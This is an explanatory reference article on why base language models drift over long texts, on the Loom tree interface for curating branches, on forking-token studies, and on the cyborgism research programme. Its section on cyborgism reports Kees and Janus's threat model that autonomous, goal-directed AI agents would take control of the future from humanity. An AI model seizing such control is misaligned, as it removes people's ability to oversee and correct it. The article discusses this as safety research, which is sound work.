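# Steering long base-model texts by choosing among branches: Loom, cyborgism and the measurement of curation

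## Base language models and why their characters drift

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Given the opening of a story, it can continue it, often convincingly for a page or two. Over many pages, the story tends to become inconsistent. A character's temperament changes, the narrator changes, or the plot shifts into another genre. Since the early 2020s, a small community of users has dealt with this by hand. They generate several continuations at each step, keep the one they like and go on from there, often in Loom, an interface that holds the continuations in a tree. Cyborgism is the name for this way of working and for the research programme built on it.

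### Writing one token at a time

At each step, the model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A text produced by this loop is called a rollout. The model stores no separate outline or character notes between steps, so a character's consistency depends on the text so far and what the network learned in training.

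Users can adjust the draw through a setting called temperature, written T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y P(y)^(1/T)

At T = 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. Suppose a diary has reached the words "Before bed I checked the", and the model gives 70% to "lamp", 28% to "glass" (a barometer) and 2% to "radio". At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 86%, 14% and 0.07%. The lower setting almost eliminates "radio", but it also halves the chance of "glass", and a diary that always uses the likeliest word is dull.

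The context window is the longest stretch of text, in tokens, that the model can read at once. Once a rollout grows longer than the window, the program has to drop the oldest part. If the window is 2,000 tokens and a diary is 10,000, the first 8,000 tokens can affect the next word only through their influence on the last 2,000.

Chat models such as ChatGPT start out as base models. Their developers then train them further, on example conversations and on people's ratings of their answers, until they reply as one particular assistant. This training makes the text more consistent and narrows the range of what the model writes. A base model has no default speaker. If the prompt is a question, the model may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

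### Characters as patterns in a document

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher Janus, gives an influential answer to the question of who is speaking when a base model writes a diary. It classes base models as simulators, which it defines as systems that predict how the state of some other system will evolve, draw a new state from that prediction, and repeat. For a base model, the system being simulated is a document. The people in the document, including the diarist, are patterns that it makes likely, and the model will continue a swindler's letters as readily as a saint's.

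*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same distinction. The simulator is the base model together with the sampling loop and whatever interface the user has, and the characters, or simulacra, exist only through it. The paper also denies that the base model has a true voice beneath these characters. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that "the model cannot do this" only ever means that nobody has yet found an entity, based on that model, that can. Any figure for how long a character lasts therefore describes one character and one opening text as much as it describes the model.

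Take the diary of a lighthouse keeper in 1890. He is terse, and he knows nothing later than that year. The prompt, meaning the text a person supplies at the start, might hold a few entries like this:

> 14 March 1890. Wind NW, fresh. Trimmed the wicks at four. One barque to the westward. Oil low.

Most rollouts that go wrong from here do so in one of three ways. The keeper may use a modern word: "Checked the radio before bed." The writing may stay good while the narrator changes from the keeper to an editor: "The diary breaks off here. The keeper's papers passed to the county museum in 1931." Or the diary may turn into horror: "Knocking at the gallery door. There is no stair on that side."

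Each of these predictions is reasonable, because many texts that open like a lighthouse diary from 1890 are museum pages, modern novels or ghost stories, and the prompt does little to rule them out.

### How one slip leads to the next

An idealised picture helps here. Treat the model as if it were weighing several kinds of document, d, that the text so far could belong to:

P(next | text) = Σ_d P(d | text) × P(next | d, text)

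Suppose that after the opening entries 95% of the weight is on a genuine diary and 5% on a ghost story, and that a line like the one about the knocking is twenty times as common in ghost stories as in diaries. If the rollout happens to sample that line, the weight on the ghost story rises from 5% to 51% by Bayes' rule. A second such line raises it to 95%. The radio has a similar effect, because it is evidence that the author is modern, which makes the next modern word more likely. No network holds a literal list of genres, but the effect runs in the same direction without one.

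Even a perfect predictor would drift like this when the prompt is ambiguous. If one in twenty documents with that opening is a ghost story, then one in twenty of the predictor's rollouts should become one, and a person who wanted a diary will count each of those as a failure.

Real models also make errors. They are trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in a rollout they read their own output, including its errors. Even if each sentence had a 1% chance of an error regardless of what came before, the chance of an error-free text would fall to one half after 69 sentences. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from this arithmetic and show that it is too optimistic, because a model's past errors make new ones more likely. They gave chat-format models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running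 sum over many turns. Then they rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which points to the length of the text as a cause. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed this effect. Models that reason at length before answering did not, but a plain rollout does not include that step. Adding numbers is very different from writing fiction, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how fast errors would build up in a diary.

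A text can recover from some slips. If the next entry reads "It was the shutter", the knocking was only the weather and the narrator is still the keeper. In the mathematics of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), drift becomes positive only once the text has settled on a meaning from which the intended one can no longer be reached. The museum editor's sentence comes close to that point, since published diaries rarely resume after a note that they have ended. It is less clear how often models recover without help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues which found that models that take a wrong turn in conversation do not recover.

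The limited context window also causes drift, but less noticeably. While the prompt is still in the window, the model writes each new entry with examples of the keeper's real manner to follow. Once those opening entries drop out, it has only its own recent imitation to follow. If that imitation has become a little chattier, the model continues in the chattier voice, because the window no longer contains the original entries that would correct it.

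In 2023 *Cyborgism* sorted such troubles into four weaknesses of the GPT models of the day, by which it mostly meant base models.

- Goal-directedness: the text evolves by local likelihood and does not converge on an end. The keeper's diary has no reason to reach the shipwreck its human author has in mind.
- Long-term coherence: the model loses the thread, partly because the window is finite and partly because each token it generates becomes evidence for later ones.
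- Staying grounded in reality: everything the model has to go on about the present situation must stand in the prompt. Unless the page keeps showing that the year is 1890, the year is open.
- Robustness: output varies widely, and small departures compound until the text no longer resembles anything in training.

This practitioners' account describes the models of that time, not necessarily later ones. The post treats the same traits as strengths for a person who steers the text.

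### What researchers have measured since

The best evidence on base models comes from Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They tested four families of models, from under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to about 70 billion. In one task, run over 5,000 examples, each model received a Reddit writing prompt and the first 128 tokens of a human-written story, then continued the story for up to 1,024 tokens. At every step they recorded the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. They compared this with the model's average surprisal on the human text, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Surprisal stayed level or fell slightly over the course of the human text, but entropy climbed as the models generated their own.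 *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported the same climb in GPT-2 and an older type of network. It also gave a worst-case bound, in which a model that differs from true text by a small amount ε can have entropy that strays by as much as ε + √(εt) at step t.

To explain why size hardly helped, Cao and colleagues propose a simple model in which a rollout derails as soon as it draws a token that appeared only once in training. The chance of this shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training examples and α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common to rare. For the stories, α was about 1.1, so the exponent is roughly −0.10 and a tenfold cut in the error takes ten billion times as much data. The measured exponents were close to this, near zero for the older families and about −0.13 for the newer ones. Results for computer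 code, which has fewer rare items, improved much faster. Lower temperature and chat training both reduced the entropy but made the models worse at predicting the full variety of human text.

The study shows that base models' text degrades with length, but not how long a character like the keeper stays consistent. A sample of 1,024 tokens is perhaps three pages long, and while entropy can detect prose that is becoming incoherent, a competent ghost story could have ordinary entropy.

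*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about modern wording. Its benchmark, built from English texts of 1831 to 1930, tests whether models give higher probability to an authentic period answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that call for a short passage in a stated setting, the base version of Talkie-1930, a model trained only on text from before 1931, preferred the authentic answer 24.9% of the time. Qwen 3.5 35B, a base model with modern training data, did so 8.0% of the time. Models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than chance on such questions because they gave modern phrasing higher probability even when the question named the period. In a free-writing test, a separate program estimated the dates of the models' text, which were off target by an average of about 105 years for Qwen2.5 7B and about 30 for the Talkie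 base model.

Giving the model more period prose to imitate may not be enough. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o, a chat model, to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. Its style still most often resembled twenty-first-century prose, and twenty examples worked no better than one. A tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period closely, though its text was less coherent. Newer chat models have made the GPT-4o result largely out of date. In the 2026 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's style usually falls within about four years of the requested date, but it exaggerates the period with stray thees and thous. All these tests use short passages, so they show the tendency to slip out of period but don't measure how it grows over a long diary.

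The slide into horror has the least evidence behind it. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that models learn the patterns of human storytelling, including rising tension, and that these patterns then steer the text, with a ratchet effect that makes departures from the user's intent increasingly hard to correct. The paper calls this argument provisional and recommends testing it directly. The slide fits what the Bayes example predicts, but that doesn't show that it happens.

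Chat training does not eliminate drift either. *ContextEcho* (2026) showed 23 assistant models long coding sessions and measured how far their assistant persona shifted. Some shifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely shifted. The sessions came largely from other models, so how far each model drifts on its own writing is still unknown.

### Base models open to the public in 2026

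Trying this requires a model without the chat training, and several developers publish one. The largest here is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which DeepSeek lists at 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for any one token. DeepSeek also offers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters and 13 billion active. Both have a context window of one million tokens, enough for several novels, so the keeper's first entries can stay in context throughout. Those entries may still influence the text less as it grows, because the models in the running-sum experiment got worse with length even when their whole history was correct and in context. The larger model is also hard to run, since its weights alone take up about 1.6 terabytes.

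The American developer Arcee AI publishes two base checkpoints from one training run of a model with roughly 400 billion parameters. *Trinity-Large-Base* comes from the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens and before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. TrueBase comes from the 10-trillion-token point, and Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes it as free of instruction data and as what many would consider a true base model. The distinction matters when measuring drift because instruction data in pretraining may make a model lean towards an assistant's manner before anybody has trained it to chat, and this might partly explain why a keeper stays steady.

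The obvious candidate for the keeper's vocabulary is a much smaller model, talkie-1930-13b-base, which did well in the 2026 benchmark. It comes from talkie, a non-profit project. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call models of this kind "vintage", a term they credit to Owain Evans. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, notes that the download is about 53 gigabytes and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model will not have the keeper mention a smartphone, but it could have him mention a wireless set or the Great War, because its training text continues for forty years after his diary.

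## How Loom and similar tools build a tree of continuations

Loom began as a response to the limits of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Mitchell's *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* describes how players could already repair a bad reply by making the model write the passage again, or by clicking on any earlier passage to edit, undo or delete it. In many sessions, players mostly retried passages.

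The game saved only one variation at each point in an adventure, according to a blog post introducing Loom that *Multiverse Writing* quotes. A player who wanted to keep two had to copy the whole adventure, and the game didn't record that the copies shared a beginning or where they diverged. Repeated copying left "a confusing profusion of adventures". Comparing continuations was also slow, because the player saw one at a time and had to compare it with the last from memory. Loom's creator built the tool for personal use with GPT-3, then used it to write stories and try out prompts.

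*Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, also proposes a tree as the remedy, in the form of a game whose players pick from a list of options on each page. The program would store every page and call the model only when a player reached the unexplored end of a branch, so that players shared the cost. That design suits readers, whereas Loom is for writers who want to see the alternatives before settling on one.

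### One cycle of generating and choosing

Loom stores a text as a tree of nodes. Each node usually holds one segment, the stretch of text between two points where the user can choose a continuation. The user selects a node, has the model write N continuations of it, reads them side by side, picks one, and repeats this from there. The continuations are children of the selected node and siblings of one another.

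Suppose the selected node holds the lighthouse keeper's entry for 14 March, and N is five:

```
14 March 1890. Wind NW, fresh. Trimmed the wicks at four. [...] Oil low.
 ├─ A  15 March. Wind W. The tender came at noon with oil.
 ├─ B  15 March. Wind W, light. Radioed the mainland about the oil.
 ├─ C  The next several leaves of the diary are water-stained.
 ├─ D  15 March. Oil low. 16 March. Oil low. 17 March. Oil low.
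 └─ E  15 March. Wind W, light. Cleaned the glass. No sail.
```

Each of the five is a branch. B mentions a radio, C has passed to an editor, and D is stuck. Either A or E would do. The person choosing, whom this reference calls the curator, takes A because a visit from the tender gives the keeper somebody to talk to, and then generates five children of A. Choosing a branch without changing its words is curation. Taking B and replacing "Radioed" with "Signalled" would have been an intervention.

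The four unused branches stay in the tree. Ten entries later, the curator may decide that the lamp should run dry on the night of the shipwreck, but the tender has already brought oil. The curator can go back to E and continue from there. The ten entries that follow A remain in case the new version turns out worse.

A curator can also go back to the middle of a segment. According to Loom's *glossary / ontology*, branching from inside a node splits it into a parent and a child, and the new branch starts from the parent. The curator can therefore easily rescue B by splitting it after "light." and sampling again, which keeps the good half of the entry and drops the radio.

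### What a node stores and what the user sees

A node's own text may be only a sentence. Its full story is the text of every node on the path from the root, the first node of the tree, down to the node itself, joined in order. Loom sends this text to the model as a prompt, up to a limit of the last 6,000 characters, according to its glossary. The keeper's entry for 14 March is 94 characters long, so about sixty entries of that length would fit, or two months of the diary. The text box still shows the whole path, so a curator may be looking at an opening entry that is no longer in the prompt.

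Nodes hold more than text. The code repository for the original program, *loom*, by the developer socketteer, lists a hidden memory that users can change from node to node, a bookmark setting and a mark for visited nodes. Loom saves the tree in JSON, a common plain-text format for structured data. An unsigned page of notes titled *loom*, apparently written with a chatbot, adds that each node records its prompt, the model's name and the probabilities of its tokens. The notes are weak evidence, but if they are right, users could later check the probability the model assigned to a passage.

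There are two main ways to view a tree. The reading view shows one path as continuous prose and hides the branches on either side. The tree view shows the nodes as a diagram, where users can collapse parts of the tree, move a node to a different parent, or merge and split nodes. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), the workshop paper that introduced the interface to researchers, found that users made such changes more easily in the diagram than in the prose.

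Trees soon outgrow the screen, so users can hoist a node, which makes it a temporary root and limits the diagram to what comes after it. In the keeper's tree, hoisting the first entry for April would hide March and all its abandoned branches, but it would not shorten the prompt, because hoisting changes only the diagram. Users can also name a single node with a bookmark, or mark a chapter, which covers a node and its descendants down to the start of the next chapter. Reynolds and McDonell added floating notes, which sit outside the tree, after noticing that users kept a separate text file open for passages they liked.

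A model working alone can only make branches diverge, but a person can also join them. The interface in Reynolds and McDonell's paper allowed this by letting a node have several parents. The keeper might fall ill in one branch and run out of oil in another, and both branches could lead to the same dark night and the same wreck. The interface also allowed loops, which the paper recommends for stories about time travel. However, a node with two parents has two pasts, and the reading view and the prompt can each follow only one. Loom's glossary describes a simpler arrangement in which a node can have only one parent for now. The glossary is part of the documentation for an alpha release, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

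Loom also has what socketteer calls a block multiverse mode, which plots the probabilities of possible next tokens as blocks, followed by the tokens that could come after each of them. After the keeper's "Before bed I checked the", the plot would show "lamp" at 70%, "glass" at 28% and "radio" at 2%. If the model follows "glass" with a comma half the time, that two-token sequence has a probability of 28% × 50% = 14%. Clicking on "glass" rescales the plot as if the word were already in the text, so the comma then gets 50%. A user can also paste in an existing continuation and see its route through the plot in black, which shows where the model would probably have continued differently.

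Another command lets a person step through the alternatives to a single token in finished text and replace it with one of them. This falls between curation and intervention, because the new token comes from the model's own list but can be one that the model gave a 2% chance.

### The multiverse framework and its first users

Reynolds and McDonell call language models "multiverse generators", after the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. Similarly, sampling a model several times from the same text produces several continuations that develop separately. Reynolds and McDonell argue that human imagination works in a similar way. A reader following a mysterious mentor through a novel keeps in mind both the version in which he is good and the one in which he is a villain, and much of the story's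 effect comes from not knowing which is true.

The framework usefully distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Dynamic multiplicity is uncertainty about what happens next from a known situation, such as whether the barque will reach harbour or strike the rocks. Interpretational multiplicity is uncertainty about what the situation already is. The entry "Oil low" might mean that the tender is late or that somebody has been stealing oil. Similarly, the keeper's diary might be genuine or the start of a ghost story. Sampling several branches reveals such ambiguities, because only some branches will include a thief.

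One reader of the framework doubted that it describes anything special about language. A chess engine such as Stockfish also scores many possible moves at each step, and a standard formula can turn those scores into probabilities, giving a tree that splits ever more finely. The reader suspected that people find the idea more profound for language models only because people are so good at reading meaning into text.

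This seems right about branching. Any random process with steps has a tree of outcomes, and calling the tree a multiverse explains nothing about how a model writes. Interpretational multiplicity separates stories from chess, where the board shows the present position completely, but not from poker, where a player has to guess both the cards an opponent holds and the cards still to come. None of this counts against Loom, whose tree is useful if people write better or more easily with it.

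The evidence on users is thin. Reynolds and McDonell gave successive versions of the interface to five beta testers over several months. With GPT-3, the testers wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages, which the paper describes as often astonishing in their "ingenuity and beauty". Three of the five reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined. Design flaws could also spoil a user's feeling of owning the work. The paper reports no comparison group, no ratings by outside readers and no count of how many branches the testers threw away. It therefore shows little more than that a few keen people found the tool worth using for a long time.

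The testers found it surprisingly easy to keep a story consistent over long stretches, even though GPT-3 could read only a small part of it at once. The paper attributes much of this to curation. When an interface made it easy to generate text but hard to edit or rearrange it, users became passive and relied on whatever the model offered. Reynolds and McDonell thought this was fun, like an open-ended adventure game, but not what a writing tool was for, so they began making editing easier. The number of interventions counted in such a tool will depend partly on how many clicks an edit takes.

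### Where to branch

The simplest rule is to branch after a fixed number of tokens. Reynolds and McDonell point out that this often puts the branches in the wrong place. At many points in a text only one token makes sense, and the model gives it a probability above 99%. For example, the keeper's next letter after "Wind N" is nearly certain if the same direction has come up all week. If a token has 99% probability, five independent samples will all begin with it 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). They may diverge later in the segment, but branching at that token adds nothing. Forcing the five to begin with different tokens is worse, since at least four must then start with a token that has a very low probability.

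Adaptive branching sets the number of branches at each point according to the model's uncertainty. The program collects distinct tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, and gives each one a branch. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15. Taken in order, the first two total 0.70 and the third brings the total to 0.85, so there are three branches. A token with a probability of 0.99 passes the threshold alone and gets the only branch. Reynolds and McDonell's version samples the tokens instead of ranking them, so an unlikely token can sometimes get in early and the number of branches can vary. The resulting tree has long unbranched stretches between points where the text could go several ways.

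A drawback of this method is that it leaves out unlikely words. In the keeper's last line before bed, "lamp" at 70% and "glass" at 28% together pass the threshold, so "radio" never gets a branch. That suits a curator who wants a steady Victorian keeper, but one looking for a surprise would have to raise the threshold and read many more branches.

A harder problem is that uncertainty about the next word differs from uncertainty about the story. The model may give "barque" and "schooner" similar probabilities when the choice doesn't affect the plot. It may also give nearly all the probability to a small word when a rare alternative would change the direction of the text.

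### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for individual tokens that change the outcome, which they call forking tokens. In one of their examples, a story begins "Billy woke up in a", and the next word could be "hotel" or "spaceship". They also suspected that even words like "a" or "the" might be forking tokens.

The researchers began with one text, generated by taking the model's most likely token at every step. At each position in that text, they sampled 30 continuations from the original token and 30 from every alternative with a probability of at least 5%. A second model read each continuation and recorded its outcome, such as its answer to a question. This gave the probability of each outcome at every position. The researchers then used a statistical test to look for positions where these probabilities changed suddenly.

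In one example, the model had to name an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the text named Mia Sara. After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara as the answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis, even though the parenthesis contained nothing needed for the calculation.

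The frequency of such jumps varied greatly between tasks, each of which had 30 examples. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one jump in 63% of the examples that asked the model to join the last letters of several names, 43% of the general-knowledge questions, none of the coin-flip puzzles, and 7% of the short stories (two out of 30).

The stories look less settled on a second measure, the probability that a fresh rollout would reach the end without sampling a token that greatly changed the odds. With two possible endings, the threshold for such a change corresponds to a move from 50–50 to about 92–8. The chance of avoiding any such token averaged only 27% for the stories, about the same as for several of the reasoning tasks. Both results can hold because the first concerns jumps along the text the model wrote, while the second adds up the risks from all the tokens it might have written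 instead, which can be large in total even if each is small.

The story result also needs care because the study recorded only which ending the model reached, after a prompt that gave it a first sentence and two possible endings. A story that changed narrator halfway but reached the same ending would count as stable. The model was an older one, GPT-3.5, in a version that continues text but that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks may arise when new words change which hidden pattern best explains the text, which is close to the account of the keeper's diary turning into a ghost story.

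A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), repeated the procedure with 200 samples for each alternative token, and 1,000 in a few cases. Most of the flicker in the odds disappeared, leaving long stretches in which the odds stayed flat or moved slowly, broken by a few sharp forks. The flicker had come from the small samples, and it shrank with the square root of the sample size, as sampling noise should. If 40% of a node's continuations would turn into ghost stories, the share a curator sees among five children has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The error falls to 9 points with 30 samples and about 3.5 with 200. A curator who sees two ghost stories in one batch of five and none in the next therefore has no good reason to think that the text added between the batches caused the difference.

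The same experiment tested sampling at fixed intervals. Near the forks, with 30 samples for each alternative, the error in the estimated odds rose from 0.07 when the researchers sampled at every fourth token to 0.16 at every sixteenth. An error of 0.16 means that 16 percentage points of probability were on the wrong outcomes. Wider gaps added almost nothing to the error because the method was already missing the fork. Away from the forks, wide spacing did little harm. The experiment used two small models with 8 billion parameters each, both trained beyond the base stage, to answer multiple-choice questions, so the distances may not carry over to fiction.

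If forks in a diary are about as abrupt, a tool that branches once a paragraph will usually have its forks inside the segments, where random sampling settles them before the curator sees the text. This is less of a problem for a person than for an automatic search, because a person can read the finished segment, see that it has gone wrong, and split the node just before the word that caused it. Finding forks in advance takes far too many tokens for ordinary writing, since the 2024 method used about a million to analyse a single short text.

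### Why the curator has to prune

A full tree quickly grows too large for anyone to read. If every node has five children, there are 5 nodes at the first level, 25 at the second and 125 at the third. At the tenth level there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, and each ends a different version of the story. The model would have to write 12,207,030 segments to fill all ten levels.

Following a single path produces far less text than generating the full tree. At each step, the curator reads five branches, keeps one, and generates children only for that one. Ten steps take 50 samples, of which ten make up the story and 40 stay in the tree as alternatives. If each segment is 100 tokens, or about 75 words, the curator reads 3,750 words to get a 750-word story, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. The full tree would contain over 900 million words, and reading it at the same speed would take about seven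 years without a break.

A curator who prunes at every step reads less but may discard a branch that starts dull and would have become good by the third entry. Looking two levels ahead before each choice would help, but it means reading 30 segments per choice instead of five. A curator can instead look further ahead at the points that seem to matter and take the first acceptable branch elsewhere. No general rule for doing this has nearly enough evidence from users to support it.

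### What later tools changed

Later tools kept the cycle of sampling and choosing, and mostly changed where it happens or what counts as a branch. The original Loom has also moved on from GPT-3. Its instructions now explain how to run a model on the user's own computer. Their example is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is a base model because it lacks the "Instruct" label that Meta puts on its chat versions.

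Obsidian Loom, from February 2023, puts the tree inside the note-taking program Obsidian. The software directory Ecosyste.ms has a copy of its instructions. A keystroke at any point in a note generates a set of child nodes from the text up to the cursor, and a side panel shows the tree and the full text of the current node and its siblings. The add-on requests completions, which are direct continuations of a text, from services such as OpenAI and Cohere. Completions are the way to use a base model, but the user has to find a service that still offers one.

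textile, formerly called loompad, has the controls of a handheld games console and shows the whole tree in a small map. Up and down move along a path, and left and right move between siblings. Its developer, deepfates, in *textile*, sets three branches for a fresh node and lets the user choose how long segments can be, from single words (at most 12 tokens) through sentences (120) and paragraphs (400) to pages (900). This changes the work a good deal. At the sentence setting, a curator can stop the keeper's radio before it has any consequences, while at the page setting the model may already have added a telephone. There is also an automatic mode in which the model picks the branches itself. textile gets its models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many of them, and the families it lists, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, are mainly chat models.

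Other projects build the tree out of conversations. OpenLoom, a standard for loom interfaces, lets a conversation branch at any message that has more than one continuation. According to the same chatbot-assisted notes on *loom*, two command-line programs also branch conversations. GitLoom works with Claude and saves each branch with Git, a version-control tool, while CLooI rewinds and forks chat transcripts. A whole message is a large unit to accept or reject. Since chat training narrows what a model writes, the siblings in such a tree will also tend to be more alike than a base model's.

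*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at MIT and the University of Washington, describes the interface that differs most from Loom. Its branches represent different decisions about a question, rather than samples of text that continue a document. Given an open-ended question, such as whether people should fear death, the system works out the decisions behind an answer, for example whether death is a loss of future goods or simply nothing, and lays out the conclusions that different decisions lead to. The user can change a decision and see what follows. The project page presents the interface as an alternative to the single confident answer of a chatbot and does not name the models behind it.

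Ye and colleagues tested it with 15 people, five each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. All five philosophy students revised their essays after using it, and four of the five poetry students said they had learned something new about poetry. But in the philosophy and poetry tests, everyone used an ordinary chatbot before the new interface. Some of the revisions may have come from having another session to think, and reversing the order for half the participants would have shown how many.

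## What practitioners of cyborgism do, and what critics object

Loom's creator first used it to write stories and try out prompts. In 2023, *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees and Janus, proposed using such tools to speed up research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Goals from the person, text from the model

Under the proposal, a person sets the goals, remembers where the text is going and checks it against reality, while a base model generates a large amount of varied text. In the lighthouse keeper's diary, for example, only the curator knows that a shipwreck is coming. Kees and Janus call the pair a cyborg, as long as human preferences alone coordinate the thinking.

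Under this arrangement, the weaknesses of base models become useful. A text that veers off after a small change is also easy to redirect. A model whose only context is the prompt can produce a fresh approach to a problem, which is hard for someone who has been stuck on it. Because the model has no fixed character, it will reason from any premise, however strange. Uneven quality is a serious fault in a commercial chatbot, where every bad answer reaches a customer, but it matters much less to a curator who keeps only the best answers.

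Kees and Janus oppose the obvious alternative of fixing the weaknesses, because a model that pursued goals, stayed on topic, had situational awareness and behaved reliably would be close to being an autonomous agent, an AI system that chooses its own actions to reach its own ends. They expect such agents to take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. They think developing systems that only follow orders or only answer questions is hardly safer. Even a question-answering system has to aim for correct answers, break problems into parts and stay on track, and work on those skills also helps people build agents.

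Their second reason was timing. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which language models would do much of the alignment research while people supervised. Kees and Janus thought that an automated researcher would be of little use until it was nearly good enough to be dangerous, so people would have only a short time to benefit from it safely. Base models were already available. Cyborgism aimed to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before humans lost control, without making that happen sooner.

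In practice, this meant building more tools like Loom and training alignment researchers until they could predict how a model would react to a change in the text. The post also describes much longer-term ideas, which it labels extremely speculative: models personalised for each user, prompts that include readings of brain activity, and groups of people who share their personal models.

Kees and Janus wrote that much of their evidence was anecdotal and that the method might not work at all. They also warned that it might lead back to agents, because making a tool more useful often means letting it make more of the decisions. They compared this to designing a missile, where a better shape and better sights improve its aim up to a point, but further improvement requires a computer that steers it. A curator's choices in Loom could similarly become training data for a program that makes the choices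 instead.

They worried most that the same methods would help people trying to make AI more powerful. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, but expected these barriers to weaken as the methods became more effective.

### One practitioner's procedure

The most detailed account of what practitioners do is an appendix to *Cyborgism*, in which Janus describes a personal method. Everything in it, including the numbers, is one practitioner's report.

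Janus started using GPT-3 through AI Dungeon in the summer of 2020 and was soon spending hours a day on it. Simulations of historical settings quickly turned into surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror. The personalities and the spirit of the period often survived these changes, partly because Janus kept retrying, cutting short or editing any completion that damaged them. Each retry took about 15 seconds, so Janus built a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games at once and showed up to a dozen completions of the same text. Loom followed once Janus could send text to GPT-3 directly.

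Janus calls the method manual iterative rejection sampling. Rejection sampling means generating candidates and discarding those that fail a test, and here the test is Janus's own judgement. One round goes like this:

1. Janus generates completions of the current text until one is good enough. This takes fewer than five on average, but some situations need 100 or more.
2. Janus selects one and continues from it.
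3. Janus deliberately picks the next place to branch, usually no more than a paragraph away.

Most of the steering comes from these choices. When Janus does write something, it is often the first half of a sentence or a single word. With the keeper's diary, this might mean typing "The tender" and letting the model finish the entry. Janus gives two reasons for writing so little: many of the texts are in styles that Janus finds hard to imitate without spoiling them, and selection with a few small interventions gives surprisingly precise control. The models were almost always base models, such as OpenAI's davinci and code-davinci-002, because chat models vary less from one sample to the next and so leave less to choose from.

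The largest tree that Janus made this way runs to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch is about 300. A tree of this kind also contains side branches that the curator liked and developed at length, so the other 97% can't all be counted as rejected. The average of fewer than five completions is hard to interpret, since Janus doesn't say how long the completions were or how many of the texts needed far more.

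For alignment work, Janus usually put an idea inside a fictional document, such as a story, an instruction manual or a comment thread, and let the model develop it. Janus also had models turn outlines into drafts, simulate alignment researchers in a debate, and write imaginary comments on unfinished posts. A running joke was that whenever a collaborator had an idea, GPT had already generated it days or months earlier.

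Yet Janus also says that GPT-3 was too weak to be "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The benefits were mostly indirect. Practice had taught Janus how such models behave, including why they do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, which Janus described in 2020, about two years before it was widely known. This may well be valuable, but it falls well short of the proposal's aims, and Janus was the person best placed to report a success. However, the intensive work with GPT-3 had lasted only about six months, and Janus expected the next generation of models to be more useful.

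### Language Ex Machina

One public product of the method is the essay *Language Ex Machina*. Janus gave code-davinci-002 only a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol that opens a block quotation, then curated the text in Loom, with occasional small interventions and edits.

The essay opens as a scholarly discussion of how words might run like a computer program. It describes an imaginary language model called Echo and coins the term "ghost entropy" for the information lost when one word is chosen and the other possible words disappear. It then becomes stranger, with comments on its own growing chaos and reminders to finish missing passages, and closes with a retelling of the Tower of Babel.

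Late in the essay, a figure called "(analyst)" picks out promising passages and feeds them back to the model. The model wrote this description, which sounds like Janus at work in Loom. But in the essay the analyst has heavily edited the text, whereas Janus reports making only small, occasional edits.

In the keeper's diary, such changes of genre would count as drift. Janus deliberately allowed them, because the goal was to reach certain concepts and the narrator could change along the way. A heavily curated text can therefore be very unstable if the curator is not selecting for stability.

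One reader responded that "curated babble is still babble". The essay's links led nowhere, it included an invented quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman, and it claimed that the ancient Greeks had trained a goose to peck at number tokens. After noticing the fakes, the reader found nothing else in the essay worth believing and thought its sentences became vague on close inspection. The reader compared it to a Rorschach blot, in which people see whatever they bring to it. Janus had warned that most of the links were dead and that not every statement was true, but the warning was in a hidden note that people could leave until after they had read the essay.

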